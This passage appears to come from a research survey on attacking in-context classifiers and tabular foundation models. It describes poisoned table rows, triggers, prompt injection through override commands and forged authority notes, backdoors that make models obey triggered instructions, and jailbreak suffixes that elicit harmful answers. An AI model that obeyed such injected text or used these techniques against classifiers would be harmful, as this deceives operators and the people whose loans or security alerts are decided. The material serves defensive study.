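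Whether a flip is sound depends on how often honest records contain errors. Suppose that identical applications always have the same true outcome, and that the genuine rows give the wrong label a probability of 11 per cent, as in TabPFN's vote above. If a share e of recorded labels are errors, the odds in favour of the wrong label after one false copy are

$$0.11\,(1-e) \;:\; 0.89\,e$$

The wrong label wins whenever the error rate e is below 11 per cent. For target rows that withstood one copy, the wrong label started with an average of 3 per cent of the vote, so it wins only if e is below 3 per cent. A model that assigns a low probability to recording errors would therefore be right to flip rows of the first kind more readily, which is the pattern Alparslan found.

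But if identical borrowers can have different outcomes by chance, one contrary record is weak evidence and should barely change the prediction. Alparslan's three signs aren't enough to tell which case applies, because a model that gave far too much weight to the nearest row would also show all three. In either case, these models receive no information that would let them distinguish a forged label from a genuine one.

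### Damage to the table as a whole

An attacker may want to lower accuracy on every query rather than change one prediction. Biloš and colleagues designed eight changes to the data to test their account of how tabular foundation models work. They applied these changes to 24 datasets, on which the unattacked models averaged about 88 per cent accuracy. Mitra, a third tabular foundation model, approximately takes a weighted vote, as TabPFN does. The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points.

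| Change | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels of the most central rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Insert false labels near the class boundary | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Insert a false label at a class's centre | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pad the data with noise | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Replace values with their rank in the column | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |
| Reweight directions of high and low variance | −8.3 | −5.0 | −8.9 |
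| Cube the values | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Apply a softened exponential | −2.2 | −2.3 | −2.5 |

False labels did modest damage, even on the rows that were closest on average to all the others. A false label at the centre of a class did almost none. Alparslan's copies were much more effective because they lay exactly where the attacker wanted the prediction to change. Both results concern a few false labels, but they measure different things, because an attack that flips one chosen loan decision may leave average accuracy unchanged.

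The largest losses came from changes to the scale of the data. To make these changes, an attacker would need to control whole columns or the program that prepares them. Replacing values with ranks keeps their order but destroys the distances between them. Mitra was barely affected because it first converts values to quantiles, which depend only on order. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.4 to 18.7 points for TabICLv2's loss of 10.1 points.

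Biloš and colleagues also retrained an ordinary neural network on the same altered data. Flipping central labels and replacing values with ranks hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than they hurt this network. Inserted false labels, noise and reweighting hurt the network at least as much as the other two models, so those losses reflect a general problem with bad data.

### False labels, triggers and altered queries in network traffic

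Nassiri and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on the same task, detecting malicious network traffic. They used two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT (traffic from household devices, some of them infected), and ran every test five times.

Relabelling malicious rows as benign had little effect at small doses. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 was still 99.6 per cent accurate with 10 per cent false labels, and TabICL was 99.2 per cent accurate. TabICL fell to 88 per cent only at the largest dose, 20 per cent. At that dose on N-BaIoT, TabICL fell to 86.9 per cent and TabPFN-2.5 stayed at 99.6. TabICL's results also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 7 points on CIC-IDS2017, so the average is a rough guide to its accuracy with any one context.

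Triggers needed far fewer rows. Ten rows out of 2,000 gave attack success rates of 96 and nearly 100 per cent on CIC-IDS2017, and on N-BaIoT they gave 100 per cent for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7 per cent for TabICL. On CIC-IDS2017, 40 rows raised the rate to 100 per cent for both models. The choice of trigger features made little difference, and the rate never fell below 91.7 per cent on CIC-IDS2017 or 96.7 per cent on N-BaIoT.

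Nearness may explain this success too. When the trigger sets features ten standard deviations above their mean, a triggered query lies far from all genuine traffic and close to the poisoned rows. Unlike Alparslan's attacker, this attacker doesn't need to know the query in advance, but has to put the trigger into it.

XGBoost, the conventional model in the comparison, had an attack success rate of zero at every dose. However, Nassiri and colleagues trained it on the clean version of the rows, so its training data contained no link between the trigger and the "benign" label. The result shows only that the trigger doesn't work on an XGBoost model trained on clean data. It is no evidence that trained models are safer, and Nassiri and colleagues cite earlier work that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost by poisoning its training data. Alparslan's comparison is fairer because the conventional models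 there were trained on the poisoned rows.

Nassiri and colleagues crowded the context with genuine rows from near the opposite class and found no measurable effect. Performance did not steadily decline even on the tenth of test rows nearest the boundary, where the harm should be greatest. Rows near the boundary may be useful evidence, since they show where one class ends and the other begins. Choosing rows differently, such as by leaving out one type of attack altogether, might do more damage.

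In the last attack, Nassiri and colleagues changed the query but not the context, using gradients from the small network that imitates the victim. The two models made the same prediction on 98 to 99 per cent of clean rows. The researchers altered correctly classified rows in 50 steps, with a limit on how far any feature could move. As a control, they added random noise within the same limit, so the difference between the two success rates shows how much the gradients contributed.

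Against TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, gradient-based changes fooled the model more often than noise did, by 35 percentage points when features could move by 0.05 standard deviations but by less than one point when they could move by 0.5. The noise control therefore showed that the high success rate at the larger limit owed little to the gradients. On N-BaIoT, the advantage of using gradients was 0.1 points at the smallest limit and 51 at the largest. XGBoost was also vulnerable at the largest limit on N-BaIoT, where optimised changes fooled it 65 per cent of the time and noise 26 per cent.

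## Instructions hidden in the text to be classified

Developers train most language models to follow instructions, so someone who can only submit a film review may be able to choose its label by writing an instruction in the review. An attacker who adds a false row to a table of loans can only misinform the model.

### How a review can act as an order

The film classifier processes its prompt, p = [I; C; x], as one sequence of tokens. It receives each token's identity and position, but no information about who wrote it. To predict the label, it combines information from all the earlier tokens, including those the reviewer wrote.

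Suppose the model gives a negative review a probability of 0.75 for the label "negative" and 0.10 for "positive". The reviewer then adds a sentence asking for the label "positive". In the model's training texts, answers usually fit the requests before them, so the added sentence might raise "positive" to 0.60 and lower "negative" to 0.25. The classifier compares only these two probabilities, so it returns "positive" with a confidence of 71 per cent (0.60 / 0.85).

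Chat models use special tokens to mark which part of the input comes from the operator and which from the user. As with any other tokens, the model has to learn how much weight to give them. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks on GPT-4 worked even though the operator's instruction was in the system message and the untrusted data was in the user's message.

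An attacker could also get the sentence into one of the examples, where it would come before every query instead of affecting only one. It might also have more influence there, because an operator who keeps the examples next to the instruction puts the reviewer's words in the trusted part of the prompt. But if a review asks for "positive" and the operator has labelled it "negative", the example is evidence that such requests don't determine the label, which might weaken the attack.

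### Target task, injected task and compromised data

Liu and colleagues define prompt injection as changing the data for one task so that the application performs another. They call the operator's task the target task and the attacker's task the injected task. Each consists of an instruction and some data.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the film classifier |
|---|---|---|
| sᵗ | target instruction | the operator's instruction and the four examples |
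| xᵗ | target data | the new review |
| sᵉ | injected instruction | a request to output a given word |
| xᵉ | injected data | the word "positive" |
| x̃ | compromised data | the review with the request added |

An attack is a function A that builds the compromised data from the other pieces:

$$\tilde{x} = A(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The model f normally returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where ⊕ joins two texts, but under attack it returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃). The simplest attack appends the injected instruction and its data to the review. Others add separators, a claim that the earlier instructions no longer apply, or a fake answer that makes the first task look finished, and a combined attack uses all three.

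The definition assumes that the attacker can't change sᵗ, which includes the examples, so strictly it doesn't cover a command hidden in an example review. To cover that case, the attacker's function would have to act on C instead of x, and the model would return f([I; C̃] ⊕ xᵗ), where C̃ is the set of altered examples.

Liu and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models and seven tasks, five of them classification tasks. When the target and injected tasks were both sentiment analysis, they injected a second review with the opposite label and asked the model to classify that one. The combined attack made GPT-4 output the second review's label in 97 of 100 sampled pairs. Since GPT-4 classified 96 per cent of reviews correctly without an attack, ordinary errors can explain few of these successes.

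The rate was 95 per cent for getting spam messages labelled as not spam and 72 per cent for getting hateful posts labelled as not hateful. The rate for hateful posts was lower partly because GPT-4 is weaker at the injected task itself, classifying only 78 per cent of those posts correctly when asked directly.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are not a guide to current systems. Across the ten models, the attack's average success rose with the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.63). Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models were more vulnerable because they followed instructions better.

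### A wrong task or a replaced task

A false label in the context and a command in a review can lead to the same wrong answer for different reasons. On the Bayesian account, a false label changes the probability that the model assigns to each possible task, and further examples can change it back. A command tells the model to replace the operator's task with another. The Bayesian account could also include following the command as a possible task, so it doesn't rule out either explanation. An experiment can still distinguish between them, because they predict different responses to the same changes.

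Take a context with one hostile example. Its review is negative, its label is "positive", and the review contains a command to label everything "positive". The classifier now labels a negative query "positive". A tester can change one part of the hostile example at a time:

| Change | If the false label caused the error | If the command caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the command, keep the false label | error remains | error disappears |
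| Keep the command, correct the label | error disappears | error remains |
| Reword the command as a neutral remark | error remains | error disappears |
| Add ten clean examples | error becomes less likely | little change |

If the error disappears in both of the first two tests, the label and the command probably cause it only in combination. The rewording should keep the original's length, position and label word as far as possible, so that it removes only the request. Otherwise, the tester might attribute to the command an effect caused by the word "positive" being close to the query.

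Liu and colleagues ran a version of the last test with the command in the query, varying the number of correctly labelled examples of the target task in GPT-4's prompt. They found that the number had little effect on the combined attack. This fits the idea that the command replaces the task, because more examples of the old task don't help a model that is now doing a new one. The examples might still have helped if they had contained injected commands and been labelled as if the commands weren't there, since they would then have shown how to treat commands as well as how to classify sentiment.

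GPT-4 also followed injected instructions to perform a different kind of task. When the target task was sentiment analysis and the attacker injected a spam-detection task, the attack scored 96 per cent. Misjudging the sentiment of a film review could not have caused this result, because the model answered whether a message was spam. An operator can block such answers by accepting only "positive" and "negative", but this filter does not catch a negative review labelled "positive".

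### False reports about the item itself

A third way added text can change a label is by giving false evidence about the answer. For example, a negative review might end with a statement that an editor has classified it as positive. The statement contains no command and leaves the task unchanged. In the Bayesian formula, it affects P(y | θ, C, x), the model's prediction once the task is known, rather than the probability of the task. A test that rewords a command as a statement therefore needs two versions of the statement, one neutral and one that makes a false claim about the label.

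Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested such claims on recent systems, using AG News articles and no labelled examples in the prompt. For each article, they picked a wrong topic at random and added a note saying that editors had verified that topic. An attack succeeded if the system changed its answer to the chosen topic. The success rate excludes articles that the system had already assigned to that topic.

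The next table shows success rates in per cent for 200 articles, with the injected text always placed after the article. The first column is for the false note alone. Each of the other columns adds one sentence to the note: another statement supporting the chosen topic, a command about how to answer that names no topic, or a sentence that also tells the model to answer with the chosen topic and no other.

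| System | False note | Further statement | Command without topic | Command with topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60 | 87 | 79 | 100 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21 | 79 | 88 | 100 |
| NLI encoder | 49 | 62 | 73 | 62 |
| open-bosun | 86 | 95 | 93 | 95 |

The first two columns contain no commands, yet two false statements changed 79 to 90 per cent of answers on the first three systems, which the researchers accessed through providers' interfaces. Adding a command raised the rate to 100 per cent. The command may not explain the whole increase, because the last sentence also ruled out the other topics.

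The encoder result is the clearest evidence that an injected note can work without the model following it as an instruction. The encoder is a small classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it doesn't generate answers to requests. A note that names a topic makes the statement "the answer is this topic" look better supported. The same thing may happen inside a large language model, but we can't tell from the encoder how much it contributes there.

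In a separate test, Yao and colleagues compared the false note with an override, a text that told the model to ignore all earlier instructions and then named the topic. On the three systems accessed through providers, the note succeeded for 16 to 50 per cent of attacked articles and the override for 2 to 14 per cent. On the encoder, the override did better, at 49 per cent against 38 per cent for the note. The two texts differ in more than the presence of a command, so this test isn't the controlled rewording that the experiment above requires.

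Another of their tests comes closer to showing whether the models follow the note as an instruction or treat it as evidence. The note named a topic and asked for a particular probability for it. When it named the article's true topic and asked for 50 per cent, a model following the instruction would have lowered its probability to about 50 per cent, but the average stayed between 97 and 99 per cent on all three systems. When the note named a wrong topic, however, asking for a higher figure raised the probability the models gave that topic. The models seem to have treated the request as evidence for the topic, and the figure as the strength of that evidence, rather than following the request literally.

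If added text counts as evidence, it should matter less when the article itself is clear. Results on two other tasks fit this. On an easy task, sorting encyclopedia entries into companies, athletes, animals and films, Kimi-K3 gave the attacker's label for 36 of about 1,800 attacked inputs. On a harder task, sorting questions into overlapping categories, it did so for 337 of at most 1,800. The attack texts also differed between the two tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

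### Security logs and industrial documents

Many security teams use language models to sort log entries, and an intruder can write text into some of the fields. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added hostile text to 120 synthetic malicious entries per test and asked GPT-4o mini to label them. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of malicious entries that the model labelled benign.

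| Added text | ASR, plain prompt | ASR, fields marked as untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Forged claim of authority | 68 | 15 |
| Imitation of the end of the log and a verdict | 17 | 17 |
| Command disguised as encoded text | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 0 per cent for direct orders and 68 per cent for forged claims shows that the same request can fail or succeed depending on who appears to be making it. It doesn't show that statements work better than commands, because the forged claims also told the model which label to give. The task may also partly explain the zero rate for direct orders. An attempt to override the analyst is itself a sign of an attack, whereas in a film review or a news article it has no bearing on the right label.

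Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would get 92 per cent of malicious entries labelled benign under the plain prompt, but the real model labelled none of them benign. They suggest that developers have trained current models against the familiar wording of these orders. A defence tested only on that wording would seem much more effective than it is.

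Limiting the model to a fixed set of labels didn't make forged authority less effective. When fields were marked as untrusted, the ASR was 33 per cent with this restriction and 15 per cent without it. The film classifier has the same restriction. Imitating the end of the log succeeded far more often when the model wrote free-form summaries of the logs than when it labelled them. Under the plain prompt, 96 per cent of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict. The classifier is therefore a harder target than a program that summarises the same text, at least for this attack.

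False information also succeeded more often than override commands in industrial documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 trials. For customs classification, the task closest to the film classifier, the rate was 59 per cent across all types of attack. Falsified facts succeeded in 74 to 97 per cent of trials, depending on the task, and override commands in 36 to 58 per cent, with customs classification at the low end.

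Override commands still work well in some settings, so their weakness on news topics and security logs isn't a general rule. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long texts, six handwritten attacks each succeeded every time against one model on a paper-review task. Without an attack, that model produced the attacker's desired result in 3 per cent of cases.

Liu, Jia and colleagues' definition of prompt injection excludes false reports, because the model still performs the target task. Yao and colleagues and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* both use the term for such attacks, however. Training a model to ignore instructions in a review doesn't train it to disregard false statements there. Detectors have a related problem, because a note about an article's topic can be genuine. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026)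 argue that a detector can't evaluate a sentence without the user's request and the surrounding text.

### A trigger that makes the model obey

Developers can train a model to answer the operator's instruction and ignore others in the data. An attacker who can contaminate the model's training data may be able to get around this. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Yulin Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model carry out any injected instruction marked by a trigger:

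$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to the injected instruction} & \text{if the trigger is present} \\ \text{response to the operator's instruction} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the backdoors described earlier, the attacker chose a label when planting the trigger. Here the attacker can choose the task later and change it from one document to the next. The attacker needs to contaminate some of the training data and then insert text into the model's input, but doesn't need to control the training program.

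Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B), each on 100,000 samples, of which 2 per cent were poisoned. The benchmark has four tasks, in which the injected instruction asks the model to output a phishing link, write an advertisement, answer an unrelated question or reveal a password from the system prompt. An attack succeeds if the response contains the answer to the injected instruction.

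The table shows the ASR, in per cent, after SecAlign, further training that teaches the models to prefer answers that follow the operator's instruction. Each cell gives the results for Qwen2, Mistral and Llama3, in that order. The third column shows the most successful of five ordinary injection attacks for each model.

| Task | Test cases | Ordinary attacks | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
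| Phishing link | 500 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 98, 98, 98 |
| Advertisement | 500 | 1.8, 1.8, 1.4 | 100, 50, 100 |
| Unrelated question | 160 | 0, 0.6, 0 | 99, 98, 90 |
| Password | 208 | 10, 56, 12 | 61, 63, 59 |

SecAlign stopped nearly all ordinary attacks in the first three tasks but very few of the triggered ones. The main exception was Mistral on the advertisement task, where SecAlign halved the triggered attack's success rate. On the password task, the trigger helped the attacker little against Mistral, because ordinary attacks already succeeded more than half the time. Three defences that only add reminders to the prompt did no better, and the triggered attack succeeded against each of them at least 97 per cent of the time in the first three tasks.

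Defences against backdoors did little better. A filter that removes training samples with high perplexity would have kept the poisoned ones, because their average perplexity was lower than that of clean samples. Chen and colleagues also mixed the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model and fine-tuned the result. This reduced Llama3's ASR to zero on the phishing task, but on the advertisement task the ASR was still 50 per cent for Llama3 and above 90 per cent for the other two models.

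The defences probably fail because each relies on a property of its own attack family that the combined attack lacks. Training against injection teaches a model to ignore injected instructions, but none of the instructions used in training carries the trigger. The model can therefore learn to ignore ordinary injections while still responding to those with the trigger. A filter for poisoned data looks for unusual text, but both the original and the injected instructions in these samples are ordinary.

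The trigger also replaced the operator's task much more completely than an ordinary command did. Without any defence, when the attacker simply appended an unrelated question, 94 to 99 per cent of responses still included the answer to the original one. That figure fell to between 11 and 21 per cent with the combined ordinary attack, and to below 1 per cent with the trigger. The film classifier returns a single label, so it can't do both the operator's task and the attacker's. A command that would only add a sentence to a chatbot's answer might therefore change the classifier's decision or have no effect.

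None of the four tasks involves a label, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the attack would change a classification. The attack's success also depends on the amount of poisoned data. On Qwen2 with the phishing task, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, or 500 samples, worked about as well as poisoning 2 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the attack success rate fell to around 70 per cent without a defence and to about 7 per cent after StruQ, an earlier form of training against injection.

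## Which attackers can reach a deployed classifier

A prompt injection attack on a film-review classifier only requires submitting a review with a hidden instruction. Most of the other attacks require write access to the examples, the template or the model's weights. Who has that access depends largely on where the operator gets the examples.

### Where the examples come from

*Introducing TabFM in BigQuery* (Sethi and Cheng, 2026) describes a preview service that runs TabFM, Google's tabular foundation model, inside the BigQuery data warehouse, where it takes its examples from business tables. An analyst writes one database query that names a table of labelled records and a table of new ones, and TabFM uses the labelled records as its context. The analyst can also supply a query that selects the labelled rows, so the examples can change from one call to the next (Google Cloud, *The AI.PREDICT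 function*).

SAP, a business software company, has a model called SAP-RPT-1.5 that makes predictions using example records included in each request. SAP also plans to let business users supply records to models from Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN.

The operator of a text classifier can write a few examples into a fixed prompt, copy them from a shared template, retrieve similar labelled cases for each query, or add cases that users have corrected. Ren and colleagues name shared templates and agent systems as settings where users may not fully control the examples.

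| Source of examples | Who can write to it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | the operator's developers | when the operator releases the new prompt |
| Shared template | its publisher | when the operator copies or updates it |
| Examples retrieved per query | anyone who can add to the pool | once the search covers the new example, for similar queries |
| User feedback | users, unless someone reviews their corrections | when the operator adds the feedback to the examples |
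| Records sent with a request | whoever prepares the records | on that request only |
| Live business table | staff and programs that record cases | at the next prediction |

Alparslan calls a context "live" if the model reads it at prediction time from a table still in everyday use, and "frozen" if the operator fixes it once and reuses it. An attacker has to add a false row to a frozen context before the operator fixes it, much as they would have to add it to a conventional model's data before training. With a live context, the attacker can wait until they know the target before adding the row. Sethi and Cheng recommend TabFM for data that changes frequently, and operators are most likely to want a live context for such data.

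A false row in a live table may still not reach the model, because BigQuery samples the labelled rows to reduce computation. If it drew 10,000 rows at random from a table of one million, a given false row would have a 1 per cent chance of entering the context. Sethi and Cheng call the sampling "intelligent" without explaining how it works, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

### Who controls the labels

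Many people can add a row to a table but can't choose its label. A bank's customer creates a row by applying for a loan, but an employee or a program later records whether the customer repaid. In Alparslan's account, the person best placed to attack both records cases with their outcomes and submits an application of their own. That person knows the application's feature values in advance. An exact copy of the application is harder to make if the bank adds values that the applicant never sees, such as an internal credit score.

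An outsider who can't set labels might still plant a trigger, because ICLAttack uses only true labels. For example, someone could post many negative film reviews that share a remark about the seats, then wait for the operator to label them correctly and use them as examples. Zhao and colleagues assume a much more powerful attacker, who assembles the whole context. The outsider would struggle to get enough of the reviews into one prompt. If the attacker wrote 5 per cent of a large pool and the operator draws 12 examples at random, only about one prompt in 450 will contain four or more reviews with the remark.

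### What each attack requires

The next table sets out the access that each published attack assumes.

| Attack | Access to a model | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows about the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGI | weights and gradients | text of the examples | a few queries of the same kind |
| advICL | a score for each label | text of the examples | the query and its true label, or similar queries |
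| ICLPoison | hidden states of a stand-in model | the pool of examples | nothing |
| ICLAttack, trigger sentence | none | examples and query | enough to add the trigger |
| ICLAttack, template | none | wording around the examples and query | nothing |
| Backdoor in the weights | supplies the model | weights and query | enough to add the trigger |
| Exact row copies | none | rows and their labels | every feature value |
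| Altered query row | weights and context, or an imitation of the model | query | the whole row |
| Instruction or false note in the text | none | query | the text that will carry it |

The attack on the query row needs no access to the examples, but its best-known version, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), gives the attacker both the model's weights and its context. The attacker changes only the query and must keep it plausible, so a loan applicant, for example, can't have a negative salary. On a credit-scoring dataset, the attack cut accuracy on cases in the positive class to 8.5 per cent for TabPFNv2 and 10.2 per cent for TabICL. The most robust of the specialised models, a neural network called STG, kept 52.6 per cent.

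White-box access is easier to get for a tabular foundation model than for a classifier a bank trained itself. Two banks that use the same release of TabICL have identical weights, which an attacker can download, and only their contexts differ. An attacker without the context may be able to build a substitute for it from similar data. Djilani and colleagues found that rows altered to cause errors in one model often cause errors in others, and that tabular foundation models are convenient stand-ins for a target model because they need little data.

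Some services also return the scores that query-based search needs. Google Cloud's function, for example, returns a probability for every possible label. An employee who can call it can see how close a prediction is to changing, but an applicant who receives only a decision cannot.

### Would such an attacker need the attack?

One objection to Zhao and colleagues' threat model is that an attacker who controls the whole deployment could add a line of code that returns "negative" whenever a review mentions the seats. This would work every time, on any model. Similarly, the publisher in Zhou and colleagues' threat model could train a backdoor into the weights instead of searching for suffixes.

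An attack through the examples may be easier to hide than one through the code or weights. A programmer checking the code would probably question a rule about cinema seats, but a dozen correctly labelled reviews look harmless. A publisher who leaves the weights unchanged will also pass any check that compares them with the original release. These advantages matter only if someone inspects the code or weights but doesn't look closely at the examples.

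An attacker can reach a classifier through its supply chain without controlling the deployment. Someone who publishes examples for a model with public weights can compute gradients on their own copy, add suffixes to the examples and wait for operators to use them. They have everything GGI requires, even though they can't change an operator's code. The attack might fail if the operator uses a different model, and Zhou and colleagues did not test their suffixes on other models. A publisher of templates could use ICLAttack's template variant in the same way, without gradients or access to anyone's queries.

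The objection is weakest for live tables. A clerk who records loan repayments normally has no authority to approve loans, but if the bank's classifier reads the clerk's table, the clerk can change a loan decision by adding a false row. A false copy of one application can change the decision on that application and leave the others almost unaffected. Relabeling hundreds of rows would make the classifier less accurate, which the bank would be more likely to notice.

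An attack adds to the risk when it lets people do something their access doesn't already allow. ICLAttack therefore adds little except concealment if the attacker already runs the classifier. Row copying and prompt injection add much more, because they can let people who are only allowed to submit or record information influence a decision.

### How retrieval changes the exposure

In 2024, Yu and colleagues studied in-context learning with examples retrieved for each query. According to Djilani and colleagues' summary of the findings, retrieval can help against altered queries but may make the classifier more vulnerable to altered examples.

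Choosing examples by similarity search could plausibly protect against altered queries and also increase the risk from false examples. If a slightly altered query still resembles the original, the search should find genuine, correctly labeled examples like it. But an attacker who can write an example can make it resemble the target. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 examples and each prompt holds five. Random selection would include a given false example in one prompt in 2,000. If the false example is an exact copy of the target, a similarity search should include it whenever the target comes up, unless the pool contains many other copies.

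Alparslan makes the same point about tabular models that retrieve rows, but notes that retrieval has two opposing effects. It leaves fewer genuine rows to counter the false copy than a full table would, but those rows are the ones most like the target. Alparslan does not settle which effect is stronger. The earlier finding that random labels do more harm among retrieved examples suggests that retrieval helps the attacker overall, at least with text.

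Retrieval also limits how many queries a false example can affect. An example written to match one loan application will rarely enter the context for a very different application. It therefore suits an attacker with a particular target better than one who wants to lower accuracy on every query.

Selecting examples by similarity may also help attacks that use triggers. A query that mentions the cinema's seats resembles other reviews that mention them, so a search could bring several of the attacker's reviews into one prompt, which random selection almost never does. How often this happens would depend on the measure of similarity, because one remark in a long review may barely affect the score.

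*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) surveys attacks on systems that retrieve documents before answering. It groups defences by when they act: during retrieval, when the system reorders the results, when the model writes its answer, or afterwards, when someone traces an error to its source. A false labelled example also has to get through the first three stages. It may get through the third more easily than a false document would, because it already contains an answer in the form the classifier uses.

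Retrieved text can also carry instructions. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) tested models by adding a second question to the search results they were using to answer the first. The results contained the answers to both questions. The models were worst at ignoring the added question when it came at the end of the results. An operator who places the most similar example last, just before the query, could give an attacker's text the same advantage.

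Attackers could use prompt injection against a tabular foundation model through an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps. Alparslan notes that an agent can assemble the tabular model's context from a request in ordinary language. The agent might follow an instruction hidden in a text field, even though the tabular model can't. If the instruction made the agent leave out some rows or add others, an attacker could poison the context without direct access to the table.

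### Weak results on closed models

An attacker only has to write to the prompt to attack a model through its examples, so the attack can be tried even on commercial models that customers can reach only through an interface. Ren and colleagues say that such attacks apply to any model, but when they ran ICLAttack on two commercial models without any defence, it seldom succeeded.

Some of the successes may have been ordinary errors. Ren and colleagues report no run with untampered examples for these models, but their clean accuracy figures allow a rough check. GPT-3.5 mislabelled 4.7 per cent of ordinary SST-2 reviews. If it made errors equally often on positive and negative reviews, it would label 4.7 per cent of positive reviews "negative" without a trigger. If half of the reviews were positive and all the errors were on those, the figure would be 9.3 per cent. The table shows the same calculation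 for all four results, in per cent, assuming four equally common topics for AG's News.

| Model and dataset | Attack success rate | Expected if errors are evenly spread | Most that ordinary errors could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SST-2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, SST-2 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5, AG's News | 5.6 | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, AG's News | 11.8 | 3.5 | 14.0 |

Ordinary errors could account for three of the four rates, though only if they fell unevenly, but they can't fully account for GPT-4o's rate on SST-2. Adding the trigger sentence seems to have caused some extra errors, but it might have confused the model even with clean examples. The attacker got the chosen label about once in 14 attempts. A spammer who sends thousands of messages might accept those odds, but they would be of little use to someone with a single loan application.

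These results concern one attack, and closed models have been more vulnerable to others. The examples edited by He and colleagues clearly lowered GPT-4's accuracy. Yao and colleagues' false editorial note changed most of the attacked answers on gpt-6-luna, a much newer system, and required access only to the article being classified.

Alparslan's evidence on tabular models is also recent, so operators of current systems have more reason to worry about people who write queries or record rows in a live table than about a model publisher who computes suffixes.

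## Adding trustworthy examples as a defence

An operator who distrusts some of the examples in a prompt can add others that they trust. Researchers have tried this defence against suffixes, triggers, altered table rows and, to a limited extent, injected instructions. It is therefore the best available test of whether a defence against one family of attacks also works against others.

### What a clean example can correct

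On the Bayesian account, each correctly labelled example adds evidence for the intended task. In the invented case where every false label tripled the odds of reversed labelling, five false labels raised the belief in reversal to 71 per cent. If each correct label divides those odds by three, two correct labels lower that belief to 21 per cent.

This argument works best for false labels and is much weaker for ICLAttack, whose examples already have true labels. Suppose the context has six positive and six negative reviews, and five of the negative ones contain the trigger. If the operator adds three positive and three negative reviews without the trigger, all six are consistent with both the real task and the attacker's rule that the trigger means "negative". The chance that five randomly placed triggers would all land on negative reviews rises only from one in 132 to one in 68. A positive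 review containing the trigger would contradict the attacker's rule, but the operator has to know the trigger to write one.

Ordinary clean examples may still weaken a trigger or an adversarial suffix, because they reduce the attacker's share of the text and may draw the model's attention away from the hostile words.

### Suffixes on film reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested the defence on their own attack, GGI. They drew a small number of clean examples at random from the same dataset and put them either before or after the attacked ones. They measured the result with a recovery rate:

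$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with defence} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack} - \text{accuracy under attack}}$$

The recovery rate is based on accuracy on negative reviews, because the attack pushes every answer towards "positive". On OPT-6.7b, GGI cut this accuracy from 93.8 to 2.0 per cent, and placing clean examples first raised it to 56.0, so the recovery rate is (56.0 − 2.0) / (93.8 − 2.0), or 59 per cent. The table gives accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews with four attacked examples, in per cent, with recovery rates in brackets.

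| Model | No attack | GGI | Clean examples before | Clean examples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 (59) | 33.8 (35) |
| Vicuna-7b | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 (81) | 17.8 (0) |
| LLaMA-13b | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 (74) | 13.2 (0) |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 (40) | 43.8 (43) |

On Rotten Tomatoes, recovery was 65 to 86 per cent when the clean examples came first and 0 to 63 per cent when they came last.

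These are large improvements for a defence that takes so little effort, but the attack kept much of its effect on the newest model. With the clean examples first, LLaMA3.1-8b still labelled 58 per cent of negative SST-2 reviews "positive". In these tests, GGI optimised its suffixes for prompts without the clean examples, but an attacker who expects the defence could include similar examples in the search.

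Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect of position to attention. In the prompts they examined on LLaMA-7b, the model attended mostly to the front of the set of examples, so clean examples helped when placed there. This explanation doesn't fit LLaMA3.1-8b, where the two positions worked about equally well, and it fits the results of their other experiment even less.

### The better position reverses

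That experiment used GGI to make chat models answer harmful requests. The attacked examples showed harmful questions with compliant answers. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of harmful requests that the model answers without a standard refusal phrase. The next table gives the ASR in per cent, again with four attacked examples.

| Model | No examples | GGI | Clean examples before | Clean examples after |
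|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 7.3 | 97.2 | 86.0 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.6 | 98.9 | 93.6 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct | 2.2 | 62.0 | 66.4 | 9.3 |

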